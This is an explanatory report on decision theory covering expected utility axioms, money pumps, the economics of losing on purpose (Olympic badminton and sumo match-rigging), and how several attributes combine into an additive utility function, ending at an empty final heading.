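# Several preferences in one utility function: how they are combined and whether the result stays coherent

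## What does a utility function say about what an agent wants?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with what the agent believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a single person. The orthodox theory describes a rational agent with one utility function, which assigns numbers to the ways things might turn out, with higher numbers for those the agent likes better. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This report calls this the single-goal description, because it gives the agent one quantity to maximize however many things the agent cares about. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early version in 1738. The modern form comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann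 and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

Most agents do care about many things, and the things conflict. Take a chess player in the last round of a tournament. She wants to win the game, she wants the prize money, and she wants other players and the public to think well of her. Result, money and reputation are attributes: respects in which outcomes differ and about which she cares. An outcome, in turn, is a description of how things turn out that includes everything she cares about, which is also how Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it. "She wins" is therefore too short to be an outcome. These three are long enough:

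- **Win:** she wins the game, collects $10,000 and earns praise for bold play.
- **Draw:** she agrees to an early draw, collects $6,000, and the spectators grumble.
- **Loss:** she plays for the win and loses, collects $2,000, and people respect the attempt.

### Preferences, and the trouble with cycles

An agent who prefers Draw to Loss ranks Draw as more desirable. Theorists disagree about what this ranking is. Some economists equate it with choice, so that an agent prefers whatever she would pick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice.

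The theory requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if the agent ranks A at least as high as C whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C.

Completeness holds automatically if preference is just choice, because the agent has to pick something, but it is a substantive requirement if preference is judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is far from obvious that a sensible person must rank these outcomes. Whether a trader could exploit someone who has no ranking is a separate dispute.

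Transitivity is harder to give up, and it is usually defended with a story about money. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., who is offered a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs the extra $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Each comparison seems sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle, so whichever job he picks, he prefers another.

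Suppose the department head lets Mr. S. switch positions for $25 each time. Mr. S. has the assistant professorship but prefers the associate one, so he pays to switch. He prefers the full professorship to that, so he pays again. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so he pays a third time and is back where he began with $75 less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves him worse off by his own preferences. The tournament player is also vulnerable to a money pump if she treats money and reputation as Mr. S. treats salary and rank, ignoring small sums when reputation favors an option but letting a large sum decide.

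Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefers A to C. She also violates transitivity, but she need not accept a swap she is indifferent to, so the cycle of trades may never start. Extending the argument to such cases requires extra premises about lotteries.

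Foresight is the more serious difficulty. If Mr. S. knows all the offers in advance, he can see that one trade will lead to another he will regret, and stop early. Gustafsson concedes that this blocks the standard money pump, and repairs the argument by asking for the money first. Mr. S. now starts with the full professorship. For a small fee, the department head will let him keep it and make no further offers. If Mr. S. refuses, the head offers him the associate professorship and, if he refuses that too, finally the assistant professorship.

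The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept it, since he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor. Turning down the associate post would therefore make him an assistant professor, which he likes less than being an associate professor. So if he refused to pay the fee, he would accept the associate post. But he would rather pay the small fee and remain a full professor. He therefore knowingly pays for a job that he could have kept by refusing all three offers.

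That argument seems to me much better than the original, but it still assumes that only the options still ahead should count at each step. An agent who makes a plan and sticks to it, whatever she comes to prefer on the way, escapes the argument, so Gustafsson needs a separate argument against this kind of resolve.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested another reason to doubt transitivity, which bears directly on agents with several goals. The attribute that matters may depend on which two options are being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of three cars, where speed decides between A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. The agent could then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome replies that a fully described option should not become better or worse merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison changes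 something the agent cares about, that change belongs in the description of the option.

### From a ranking to a number

Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options can be represented by a weak kind of utility function, one that simply gives better options higher numbers. Any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well, so their averages don't show which gamble the agent prefers. For example, an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5.

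In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" concluded that choices reveal the order of an agent's preferences but not a quantity of utility. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Preference*, a chapter of his lecture notes, that this threatened the idea of maximizing expected utility. In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a solution, which von Neumann later rediscovered, by considering how an agent chooses among gambles. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of outcomes whose probabilities add up to one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies when an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms.

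- **Completeness.** The agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Her rankings of lotteries never run in a circle, and indifference carries over from one pair to the next in the same way.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks Win above Draw and Draw above Loss, there is some probability of Win, with Loss otherwise, at which she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain Draw.
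- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If she prefers Draw to Loss, she also prefers "Draw on heads, Win on tails" to "Loss on heads, Win on tails".

Under the continuity axiom, no outcome is so terrible that an agent would refuse every chance of it, however tiny, in exchange for a modest gain. Many people reject this when the terrible outcome is death and the gain is $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

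Independence is the most criticized of the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it in 1953. In one version, people choose between two lotteries, each with a hundred numbered tickets. The first pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. But when the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is removed from both lotteries, many of the same people switch, choosing 33 tickets that pay $2,500 over 34 that pay $2,400. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in both lotteries of each pair, so under independence they should not affect the choice, and no utility function over sums of money fits both choices.

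Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

where the lottery L yields outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ. They also proved that u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Any other function that works has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero. (A technical assumption in the background is that she treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall chances.) Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has since proved both parts in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

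The chess player ranks Win above Draw above Loss. We can choose two of the utilities, so we set u(Loss) = 0 and u(Win) = 1. To find u(Draw), we offer her a choice between a certain Draw and a gamble on Win or Loss, and vary the chance of Win until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of ¾, u(Draw) must equal the gamble's expected utility, which is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

Someone else might set u(Loss) = 1 and u(Win) = 5. The same indifference then gives u(Draw) = ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4. Draw has 75 percent of the utility of Win on the first scale and 80 percent on the second, so "Draw is three quarters as good as Win" describes the scale, not her preferences. Changing the scale does not change the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the step from Loss to Draw is three times as large as the step from Draw to Win (0.75 against 0.25 on the first, 3 against 1 on the second).

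Temperature works the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20 on either scale. When two people are involved, each has her own zero and unit, so a utility of 0.75 for both the player and her opponent does not show that they care equally about anything.

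If playing on gives her a 60 percent chance of Win and a 40 percent chance of Loss, its expected utility is 0.6, which is less than the draw's, so she should take the draw. If the chance of Win is 80 percent, she should play on.

The method finds an agent's utilities by assuming that she maximizes expected utility, which may seem circular. Schwarz answers that this is how we measure anything we cannot observe directly, and that the method can fail. For example, a player might rank Draw between Win and Loss but prefer a certain Draw to every gamble on the two, even one with a 99.9 percent chance of Win. No utility for Draw would fit these preferences. The axioms identify the agents for whom the method works, so the theorem is not trivial.

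### What the number leaves out

The axioms restrict the pattern of a set of preferences, but not what the preferences are for. A player who cares only about money can satisfy all four, and so can one who would give her prize away, or one who ranks the three outcomes in exactly the reverse order. (Some critics conclude that a function that can represent such different preferences is empty, an objection that needs separate discussion.) The theorem also doesn't require a player to calculate anything or feel a desire to maximize u, only to have the preferences she would have if she were maximizing it.

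So "utility" in this sense is a value for a whole outcome, which pleasure, money or victory may affect but do not define. Draw is exactly halfway between Loss and Win in money, but three quarters of the way up in utility. The difference might come from caution about money, from the respect she would lose in a defeat, or from how little the title means to her. The 0.75 is compatible with all of these explanations because it rates the outcome as a whole, without separate values for its parts.

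The function u may describe what the agent wants, or it may only be a convenient summary of how she chooses. As Schwarz sets it out, the usual argument for maximizing expected utility needs the premise that the function found by the method is the agent's true utility function. The theorem doesn't establish that premise. It shows that consistent preferences can be represented by such a function, but not that the agent prefers good means to her ends.

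### Winning the game and getting what one wants

The same distinction applies to the word "winning". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, has described rationality as "systematized winning". In *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he defines it as choosing actions that lead to "outcomes ranked higher in your preferences". He adds that winning in this sense need not come at anyone's expense and can take the form of collaboration or self-sacrifice, although the phrase sounds like advice to beat people when taken out of context. The chess player wins in Yudkowsky's sense if she gets an outcome she ranks high, whether or not she checkmates her opponent. When her chance of winning the game is 60 percent, she pursues such an outcome by agreeing to a draw.

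Even when the slogan's meaning is clear, critics object to taking it literally. One objection is that outcomes depend partly on luck. On an imaginary planet of poor people where a lottery ticket costs more than it is worth on average, the few rich inhabitants will all have bought tickets, but buying was still a mistake. Similarly, a player who turns down the draw for an 80 percent chance of Win will lose one time in five, even though she chose correctly. She controls only her choice, and under the theory, whether it was correct depends on its expected utility at the time.

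Yudkowsky used the slogan "rationality is systematized winning" because people who keep losing tend to console themselves with how reasonably they lost. A persistent record of bad results is evidence of bad choices, though one bad result is hardly any. The essay *Rationality is not systematized winning* grants that the slogan was a remedy for this self-deception, but its author doubts that it has made anyone more effective and fears that it has made its adopters lose focus. Yudkowsky, too, has since written that more technical wording would have misled fewer readers. In decision theory, it is safer to say that the agent maximizes expected utility, and whether that involves winning any games depends on what she wants.

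All of this takes her ranking of Win, Draw and Loss as given. To reach that ranking, she weighed $4,000 against a title, and a title against the grumbling of spectators, before any axiom could apply. What has she, or the theorist who describes her, already assumed when many wants are combined into one function?

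## Can it be rational to lose on purpose?

Losing on purpose can be rational, because decision theory does not assume that a player wants to win, and she may prefer an outcome in which she loses. Deliberate losing is therefore a useful first example of how additional preferences affect a choice, before we consider how to combine them into one utility function.

Players lose on purpose for at least four reasons. Some throw a match to improve their chances in a larger contest, because the loser will meet a weaker opponent in the next round. Others lose for money or the promise of a later favor. Some lose for somebody else's sake, as when a father lets his daughter win at checkers. A few may want the loss itself, perhaps because they feel they don't deserve to win.

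To recognize someone who wants the loss itself, suppose the player could have everything she hopes to gain by losing and win as well. The bribed player would take both the money and the victory. The player with an eye on the next round would win if she met the same opponent either way, and the father would play properly if his daughter enjoyed losing just as much. Only someone who wants the loss itself would still lose. (A player who tries an unfamiliar opening in order to learn from it is not losing on purpose at all. She accepts a greater risk of defeat, but she is pleased if she wins.)

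### What a bribe has to be worth

Suppose the chess player's opponent offers to pay her to lose. If we ignore draws and the official prize money, a win is worth 10 to her and an honest loss is worth 0. If she tries to win, she succeeds with probability 0.6. The bribe is worth b on the same scale, which assumes that she can measure money and disgrace in units of winning. If she throws the game, she loses for certain and keeps the bribe, but the organizers find out with probability 0.1, and the damage to her reputation then lowers her utility by 20.

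EU(try) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EU(throw) = 0.9 × b + 0.1 × (b − 20) = b − 2

Throwing the game is better once b exceeds 8, the sum of 6 for the chance of winning that she gives up and 2 for the risk to her reputation.

The offer gives her a new option, but its appeal depends on what she cares about. We can compare three players who have the same chances of winning and of exposure and are offered the same bribe, worth 7 to a player who cares about money.

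| The player cares about | Trying | Throwing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the result | 6 | 0 | try |
| the result and money | 6 | 7 | throw |
| the result, money and reputation | 6 | 5 | try |

If she also cares about money, her best choice reverses, and if she cares about reputation too, it reverses again. All three players satisfy the same axioms, because each ranks her options by expected utility. A player who wants to lose for its own sake can satisfy them too. If losing is worth 5 to her and winning 0, trying is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and throwing the game is worth 5.

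A corrupt player can still be inconsistent. Suppose she prefers a larger bribe to a smaller one on the same terms, throws the game for a bribe worth 9, but plays honestly when offered one worth 10. She then prefers the larger bribe to the smaller, the smaller to honest play, and honest play to the larger. Her preferences are inconsistent because they form a cycle, like Mr. S.'s, not because she takes bribes.

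The economists Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, give the calculation a more general form. In their model, a player gains by selling a match at price B if

B > q(W + L) + πP − θI

where W is what she gains by winning, L what she suffers by losing, and q her chance of winning an honest match. She expects exposure with probability π, at a penalty of P, and an injury in an honest match with probability θ, at a cost of I. The chess player has q = 0.6, W = 10, L = 0, π = 0.1, P = 20 and no fear of injury, which gives 8 again. A wrestler who does fear injury will sell for less, because a staged bout is safer.

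The model calculates the buyer's highest price in the same way, from his own stakes, chances and risks, and the cost of raising the money. A deal can benefit both players if his highest price is above her lowest, and the most likely reason for this is that the match matters much more to him than to her.

"Rational" here means only that the choice fits the player's preferences. An essay on intentional losing from Santa Clara University argues that sport is shared and public, so a player who throws a game harms the institution she takes part in. If she cares about that harm, it lowers the utility of throwing the game. If she doesn't, she may be open to moral criticism, but the axioms give no grounds for it.

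### Losing a match to win a tournament

At the 2012 London Olympics, the Badminton World Federation disqualified four women's doubles pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and for conduct harmful to the sport. According to The Independent, the federation had introduced a group stage for these Games. Unlike in a straight knockout, where a pair that loses is eliminated, a pair that has already qualified from a group stage can sometimes get an easier next match by losing.

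BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) describes two matches in one evening in which players tried to lose. In one, Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli of China met Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea, and both pairs knew the winners would next face the other Chinese pair. If Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final. The longest rally of the first game lasted four shots. The crowd jeered, the referee came onto the court to warn the players, and the South Koreans won in 23 minutes.

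In the later match, a second South Korean pair played a pair from Indonesia, and the winners would have to play Yu and Wang. The referee showed a black card, which means disqualification, but withdrew it when the Indonesians protested. The South Koreans won that match too. (Two national soccer teams had also both set out to lose a match in 1998.)

A pair might prefer to lose a group match if losing improves their chance of reaching the final. Suppose reaching the final is worth 100 to the players and winning the group match is worth 3. Their probability of reaching the final is 0.5 if they lose the match and 0.4 if they win it. Losing is then worth 50 and winning 43. If losing on purpose carries a 10 percent risk of disqualification, its value falls to 45, which is still more than winning is worth. At a 20 percent risk it falls to 40, and the pair should win.

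All eight players were disqualified from the tournament, and Yu, who had won gold in 2008, announced that she was quitting the sport. The disqualifications alone don't show that the players chose badly. DW reported that people considered this the first mass disqualification in Olympic history, so the players may have had little reason to fear one beforehand. They had much more reason after the referee warned them.

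Yu said instead that her pair had already qualified and wanted to save energy for the knockout rounds. That too would be a sacrifice for the sake of the tournament, but a pair that only wants to rest doesn't mind winning, unlike one that wants an easier draw. Short rallies fit both explanations. Keeping the two Chinese pairs apart also helped Yu's teammates, so she may have been acting partly for them.

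The game scholar Juul (2012), in *Losing a Match to Win the Tournament*, asks what the players were obliged to put full effort into. The strictest answer is every moment of play, and the most lenient is that they only had to follow the rules. Between these, a rule could demand full effort to win each match, as the federation's did, or to win the tournament. Juul leans toward the tournament, but with some doubt, because losing on purpose seems worse to him in soccer than in badminton. He mainly blames the organizers for not designing a competition in which winning every match was the best strategy.

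### The eighth win in sumo

Bribes and returned favors are harder to study because the people involved hide them. The economists Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, looked for signs of them in the results of elite Japanese sumo. Their data covered 281 wrestlers and a little over 32,000 bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. Counting each bout once for each wrestler gives more than 64,000 wrestler-matches.

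An elite wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. He rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight and falls otherwise. An extra win ordinarily moves him up about 3 places, but the eighth moves him up about 11. Higher rank brings prestige, privileges and pay, and Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year.

Suppose a wrestler with seven wins faces one with eight on the last day. If each place in the ranking is worth $3,000, a win is worth about $33,000 to the first wrestler and $9,000 to the second. If an honest bout would be even, losing on purpose reduces the second wrestler's expected earnings by $4,500 and raises the first's by $16,500. Leaving aside injury and exposure, any payment between those amounts from the first to the second makes both better off in money.

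The results look as if wrestlers made such deals. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6 percent with eight. In fact, 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight.

Duggan and Levitt then compared other bouts with those in which only one wrestler was "on the bubble", meaning that he could still reach or miss his eighth win. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers on the bubble won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 on day 13, and there was no clear excess on day 11. The last-day figure hardly changed when the comparison covered only bouts between the same two men, so it doesn't come from stronger wrestlers happening to be on the bubble.

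Rigging an even bout raises the intended winner's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If rigging caused the whole 25-percentage-point excess in the win rate, about half of these last-day bouts were rigged.

### Effort, kindness or a deal

A wrestler who needs his eighth win may try harder and so win more often without any cheating. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for patterns that effort could not explain.

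Their best evidence comes from the next time the same two wrestlers met. The wrestler who had been on the bubble won about 7 percentage points less often than expected, and by the meeting after that his results were back to normal. The dip was sharp only if he had won the earlier bout. A promise to return the favor gives him a reason to do worse against the same man in the next tournament, while extra effort in the earlier one does not.

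Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers gave back about two thirds of the extra wins in this way. Because a wrestler who gave up a whole win got back only two thirds of one on average, they suspect that cash made up the difference, though they have no direct evidence of payments. The chess player may also need more than a promised win. A guaranteed win next time raises her chance from 0.6 to 1, which is worth 4 if that win matters as much as this one, but she needs 8. The promise is enough by itself only if she expects the later win to matter at least twice as much.

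Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met and one needed the win, that wrestler's win rate was 26 percentage points higher than in their other bouts. In bouts involving a supposedly clean wrestler, needing the win made no detectable difference. If extra effort explained the increase, clean wrestlers should also have won more often when they needed to. This seems to me strong evidence of rigging, provided the two former wrestlers did not base their lists on the suspicious results themselves.

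The excess also disappeared in three tournaments held during press coverage of match-fixing allegations. Wrestlers try just as hard when reporters are watching, but the threat of exposure makes a deal riskier, as it does for the chess player. Three tournaments are a small sample, however, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of the three versions of the analysis.

Other tests are less decisive. The excess disappeared when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's special prizes. Duggan and Levitt count this as evidence of rigging, since such a wrestler would not sell a bout. But he would also try harder, so the effort explanation predicts the same result. They also expected deals to be more common between wrestlers who met often, but found no sign of this. However, if wrestlers from two training stables had done well on the bubble against each other in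 the past, they tended to keep doing so. Effort does not easily explain that pattern, which may mean that the stables arranged deals for their wrestlers.

Wrestlers in the lower divisions fight seven bouts in a tournament, and their fourth win matters as the eighth does in the higher divisions. Hori and Iwamoto, whose data cover some 390,000 bouts up to 2012, found that these wrestlers did not win more often than expected when they were on the margin of a fourth win. They point out that lower-division wrestlers have little money for bribes and little chance of a rematch in which to return a favor. Trying harder requires neither, so the result is further evidence against the effort explanation.

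A wrestler might also lose on purpose out of kindness, because his opponent needs the win more. Duggan and Levitt dismiss this in a footnote as unlikely among athletes, because a loss costs a wrestler roughly $10,000. By their figures, a wrestler who loses on purpose gives up a chance at 3 places in the rankings and gives his opponent an equal chance at 11. He should do this without payment if he values his opponent's rank more than 3/11, or about 27 percent, as much as his own. That is a lot of concern for a rival, but it is believable between friends.

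The rematches are evidence against pure kindness, because kindness alone gives the man who was helped no reason to lose the next match unless his helper now needs the win. But friends who feel they owe each other something would also lose in return. So I think the footnote dismisses kindness too quickly, even though the case against effort as the explanation is strong.

### Later data and the 2011 investigation

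Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) extended the study to 2006 in *Corruption in Professional Sumo* and found that the signs of rigging weakened after January 2000 and returned between 2003 and 2006. The special value of the eighth win disappeared and returned over roughly the same years. In Playing Pasts, the historian Wray Vamplew reports their finding that, from May 2003 to November 2006, wrestlers on the bubble won 9 percent more often than expected, and those who won were 13 percent less likely to win the next meeting.

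Dietl and colleagues think this supports the view that the ranking system gives wrestlers a reason to rig bouts. But differences in effort could also explain the gap between 2000 and 2003, because a wrestler has less reason to try hard for an eighth win when it is worth no more than any other. The reversal in the rematches is still better evidence of rigging. Hori and Iwamoto doubt the ranking explanation because they don't believe the importance of a winning record to wrestlers changed much in those years.

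Their own figures cover elite wrestlers below the top four ranks over a longer period. The last column shows how much less often a wrestler with a bubble win late in one tournament beat the same opponent in the next.

| Period | Extra wins on the last day | Change at the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27 points | −15 points |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 11 points | −3 points (not significant) |
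| May 2011 to July 2012 | 7 points (not significant) | −3 points (not significant) |

The last row begins just after a scandal. In February 2011, news broke that police investigating wrestlers' bets on baseball had found text messages about rigged bouts on seized phones. The Japan Sumo Association, which had always denied match-fixing, canceled its spring tournament. The association then disciplined 21 wrestlers and two stable masters and admitted that match-fixing existed, according to The Japan Times' *Sumo must clean up its act* (2011).

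The number punished eventually rose to 25. According to The Japan Times' *Sumo panel concedes match fixing deep rooted* (2011), the investigators believed others had probably taken part and could not deny that wrestlers had rigged bouts in the past. They had little hard evidence apart from text messages and testimony, and many of the accused called the investigation unfair. One expelled wrestler, Sokokurai, went to court, and the judges found the evidence against him insufficient. The Japan Times' *JSA won't appeal court ruling to reinstate Sokukurai* (2013) reports that the association apologized and took him back.

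The investigation established that some wrestlers had rigged bouts, which match results alone could not prove. It did not establish how many had done so or confirm that any particular bout from the 1990s was rigged, but it makes the statistical case more credible. Hori and Iwamoto checked the results from March 2000 to January 2011 and found that when two of the wrestlers later punished met late in a tournament, the one on the bubble won about 20 percentage points more often than expected. When neither wrestler was later punished, the excess was under 5 points but still statistically significant, so others may also have rigged bouts. Their separate study, *Are yokozuna sacred?* (2013), found signs that even grand champions had taken part.

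It is less clear that rigging stopped after the scandal. The estimate of 7 points for 2011 and 2012 comes from only eight tournaments and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true figure could be zero or as high as the 11 points of the previous decade. Hori and Iwamoto also note that their method can't distinguish wrestlers who stopped rigging bouts from wrestlers who learned to hide it better.

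### The same loss from different motives

When a wrestler goes easy on his opponent, the sumo association calls the bout *yaocho* if money changes hands and "under-powered sumo" if it doesn't (Gould 2011, *Yaocho update*). The two could look identical to spectators. Gould finds it astonishing that the investigation reported no overlap between them, given that the association had publicly criticized some wrestlers for under-powered sumo when match-fixing was apparently rampant.

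We can't infer the chess player's motive from her loss alone, because different motives can lead to the same choice. Trying to win is worth 6 to her. She might throw the game for a bribe worth 9, minus 2 for the risk of exposure. She might accept a bribe worth only 4, with the same risk, because her opponent is a friend whose success is worth 5 to her. Or she might take no bribe and run no risk, because her friend's success is worth 7 to her. In each case, throwing the game is worth 7, more than the 6 for trying, so she throws it.

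An observer who sees her throw one game can infer only that losing on purpose was worth at least 6 to her. To learn more, he would have to see her choose again with one thing changed, such as a smaller bribe, a stranger in place of the friend, or a higher risk of getting caught. If she still throws the game against a stranger who pays her nothing, friendship and money can't have been her only reasons.

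## How are winning, money and reputation put on one scale?

The bribery example added a bribe worth 7 to a disgrace worth −20, as if money and reputation were measured on the same scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide this common scale. Calculating the utility of a whole outcome from separate numbers for the result, the money and the reputation requires further assumptions about the player's preferences. Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory, studies which assumptions are needed.

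Building the number from parts saves a lot of work. Suppose an agent cares about ten things, each of which either happens or doesn't. They can combine in 1,024 ways, so a full description of her values could take 1,024 numbers (*Separability*, the next chapter of Schwarz's lecture notes). If the values add up, 20 numbers are enough. People also find it easier to compare options that differ in only one respect. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) give the example of a buyer who can easily choose between a Dell and an Apple computer with identical specifications, but has much more trouble if they also differ in speed, storage, screen size, memory and price.

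### Trade-off rates and indifference curves

Leave the result of the game aside for now, and suppose a poll measures the chess player's reputation as the percentage of fans who approve of her. She is indifferent among these three combinations:

- $2,000 and 80 percent approval
- $4,000 and 60 percent approval
- $8,000 and 40 percent approval

On a graph of money against approval, the line through these points is an indifference curve. She likes every combination on the curve equally, and prefers any point on a higher curve. Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) draws such curves for a company president who cares about next year's profit and market share.

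The slope of the curve shows her trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute she gives up for one more unit of another. Between $2,000 and $4,000, she gives up 10 points of approval for each extra $1,000. Between $4,000 and $8,000, she gives up only 5. A statement such as "a point of approval is worth $100 to her" is therefore true only on one stretch of the curve.

An interviewer can also use her trade-offs to measure how much she values different amounts of money. In the method that Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe, the interviewer picks a fixed step in another attribute, say from 40 to 60 percent approval, and asks how much money would make up for going without it. If she has $2,000, she needs another $2,000, because she is indifferent between $2,000 with 60 percent approval and $4,000 with 40 percent. Starting from $4,000, she needs a total of $8,000 to make up for the same step,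 and starting from $8,000 she needs a total of $16,000. These raises are equally valuable to her because each makes up for the same loss of approval. If $2,000 has a value of 0 and each raise adds 1, then $4,000 has a value of 1, $8,000 of 2 and $16,000 of 3.

The interviewer then reverses the method and uses the raise from $2,000 to $4,000 to mark off equal steps in approval. This gives 40 percent a value of 0, 60 percent a value of 1 and 80 percent a value of 2. The three combinations in the list now have values of 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0, which all total 2, as they should.

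Money and approval are now on one scale in the sense that they share a unit, though each has its own zero. Adding 5 to the value of every sum of money doesn't change her ranking, but doubling the values of money without doubling those of approval does. Abdellaoui and Gonzales state the theorem that when values are added together, the preferences determine them except for one common unit and a separate zero for each attribute.

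### When the values add up

The ruler works only if the step from 40 to 60 percent approval is worth the same to her whatever she earns. More generally, her value function is additive if it has the form

V(result, money, reputation) = V₁(result) + V₂(money) + V₃(reputation).

In his 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed when preferences can be represented by an additive utility function. Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences and cares about at least three attributes. Leaving aside a technical condition for infinite sets of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if her trade-offs among any group of attributes never depend on the levels of the others. *Separability* calls such preferences strongly separable.

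Additive values require this because V₁ contributes the same amount to two outcomes with the same result, so it cancels out of the comparison. The difficult part of the proof is the converse, deriving an additive function from separable preferences.

The chess player might easily break the condition. Suppose that after a win she prefers $6,000 and praise to $10,000 and complaints about dull play, because complaints would spoil the title for her. After a loss she prefers the $10,000 and complaints, because fans will soon forget the game. Other things being equal, she always prefers more money to less and praise to complaints, so each preference seems independent of the other attributes. But to match her choice after a win, V₂($6,000) + V₃(praise) must be greater than V₂($10,000) + V₃(complaints), and to match her choice after a loss it must be smaller, so no additive function fits.

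*Separability* suggests that such a failure may mean the list of attributes is incomplete. Someone who enjoys wine occasionally but not every day does not value each day's wine separately, because she also cares about variety. Likewise, the chess player may want to be a popular champion, in addition to wanting to be a champion and wanting to be popular. Adding that desire to the list could make the values add up again, but a theorist who is free to add any attribute can repair any failure this way.

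With only two attributes, Debreu's condition is too weak. If reputation stays fixed, only money is left to vary, so the condition requires little more than that she always prefers more money. A further requirement, the Thomsen condition, fills the gap. Suppose she is indifferent between $2,000 with a mixed reputation and $6,000 with a poor one, and also between $6,000 with an excellent reputation and $10,000 with a mixed one. If her values add up, then

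V($2,000) + V(mixed) = V($6,000) + V(poor)

V($6,000) + V(excellent) = V($10,000) + V(mixed)

Adding the two equations and canceling the common terms leaves V($2,000) + V(excellent) = V($10,000) + V(poor). She must therefore be indifferent between $2,000 with an excellent reputation and $10,000 with a poor one. If she prefers one to the other, no additive function represents her preferences, even though she always likes more money and a better reputation.

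### A stronger condition for gambles

Even if an additive function ranks all sure outcomes correctly, its averages may rank gambles wrongly. Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

- **Together:** heads makes her rich and admired, and tails makes her poor and disgraced.
- **Apart:** heads makes her rich and disgraced, and tails makes her poor and admired.

Both gambles give her a 50 percent chance of riches and a 50 percent chance of admiration. They differ only in whether riches come with admiration or with disgrace. If her utility is additive, she must be indifferent between them, because both have the same expected utility: ½ × [u(rich) + u(poor) + v(admired) + v(disgraced)].

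Fishburn proved that the reverse holds too. An agent who maximizes expected utility has an additive utility function if only each attribute's own probabilities matter to her, and even-chance gambles like these are enough to test it. For two attributes the proof takes a few lines. Set the utility of "poor and disgraced" to 0. If she is indifferent between Together and Apart, then

½·U(rich, admired) + ½·0 = ½·U(rich, disgraced) + ½·U(poor, admired)

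Doubling both sides shows that the utility of being rich and admired equals the utility of being only rich plus the utility of being only admired. If the same indifference holds for every other amount of money and level of reputation, every outcome's utility is the sum of a part for money and a part for reputation.

Fishburn doubts that people generally meet this condition. His example compares two gambles on a person's earnings over two years. The first gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second gives an even chance of $5,000 and then $100,000, or $100,000 and then $5,000. He suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble, which guarantees one good year. He finds the condition more plausible when the attributes are different in kind, as money and reputation are. But a person can also want insurance across different kinds of goods, such as a good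 reputation in case she ends up poor.

Such a preference doesn't violate the independence axiom, despite the similar name. That axiom is about alternative outcomes of a lottery, only one of which will happen. She can have both riches and admiration, and each can change how much the other is worth to her. A player can therefore satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without having an additive utility function.

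### Letting money and reputation affect each other

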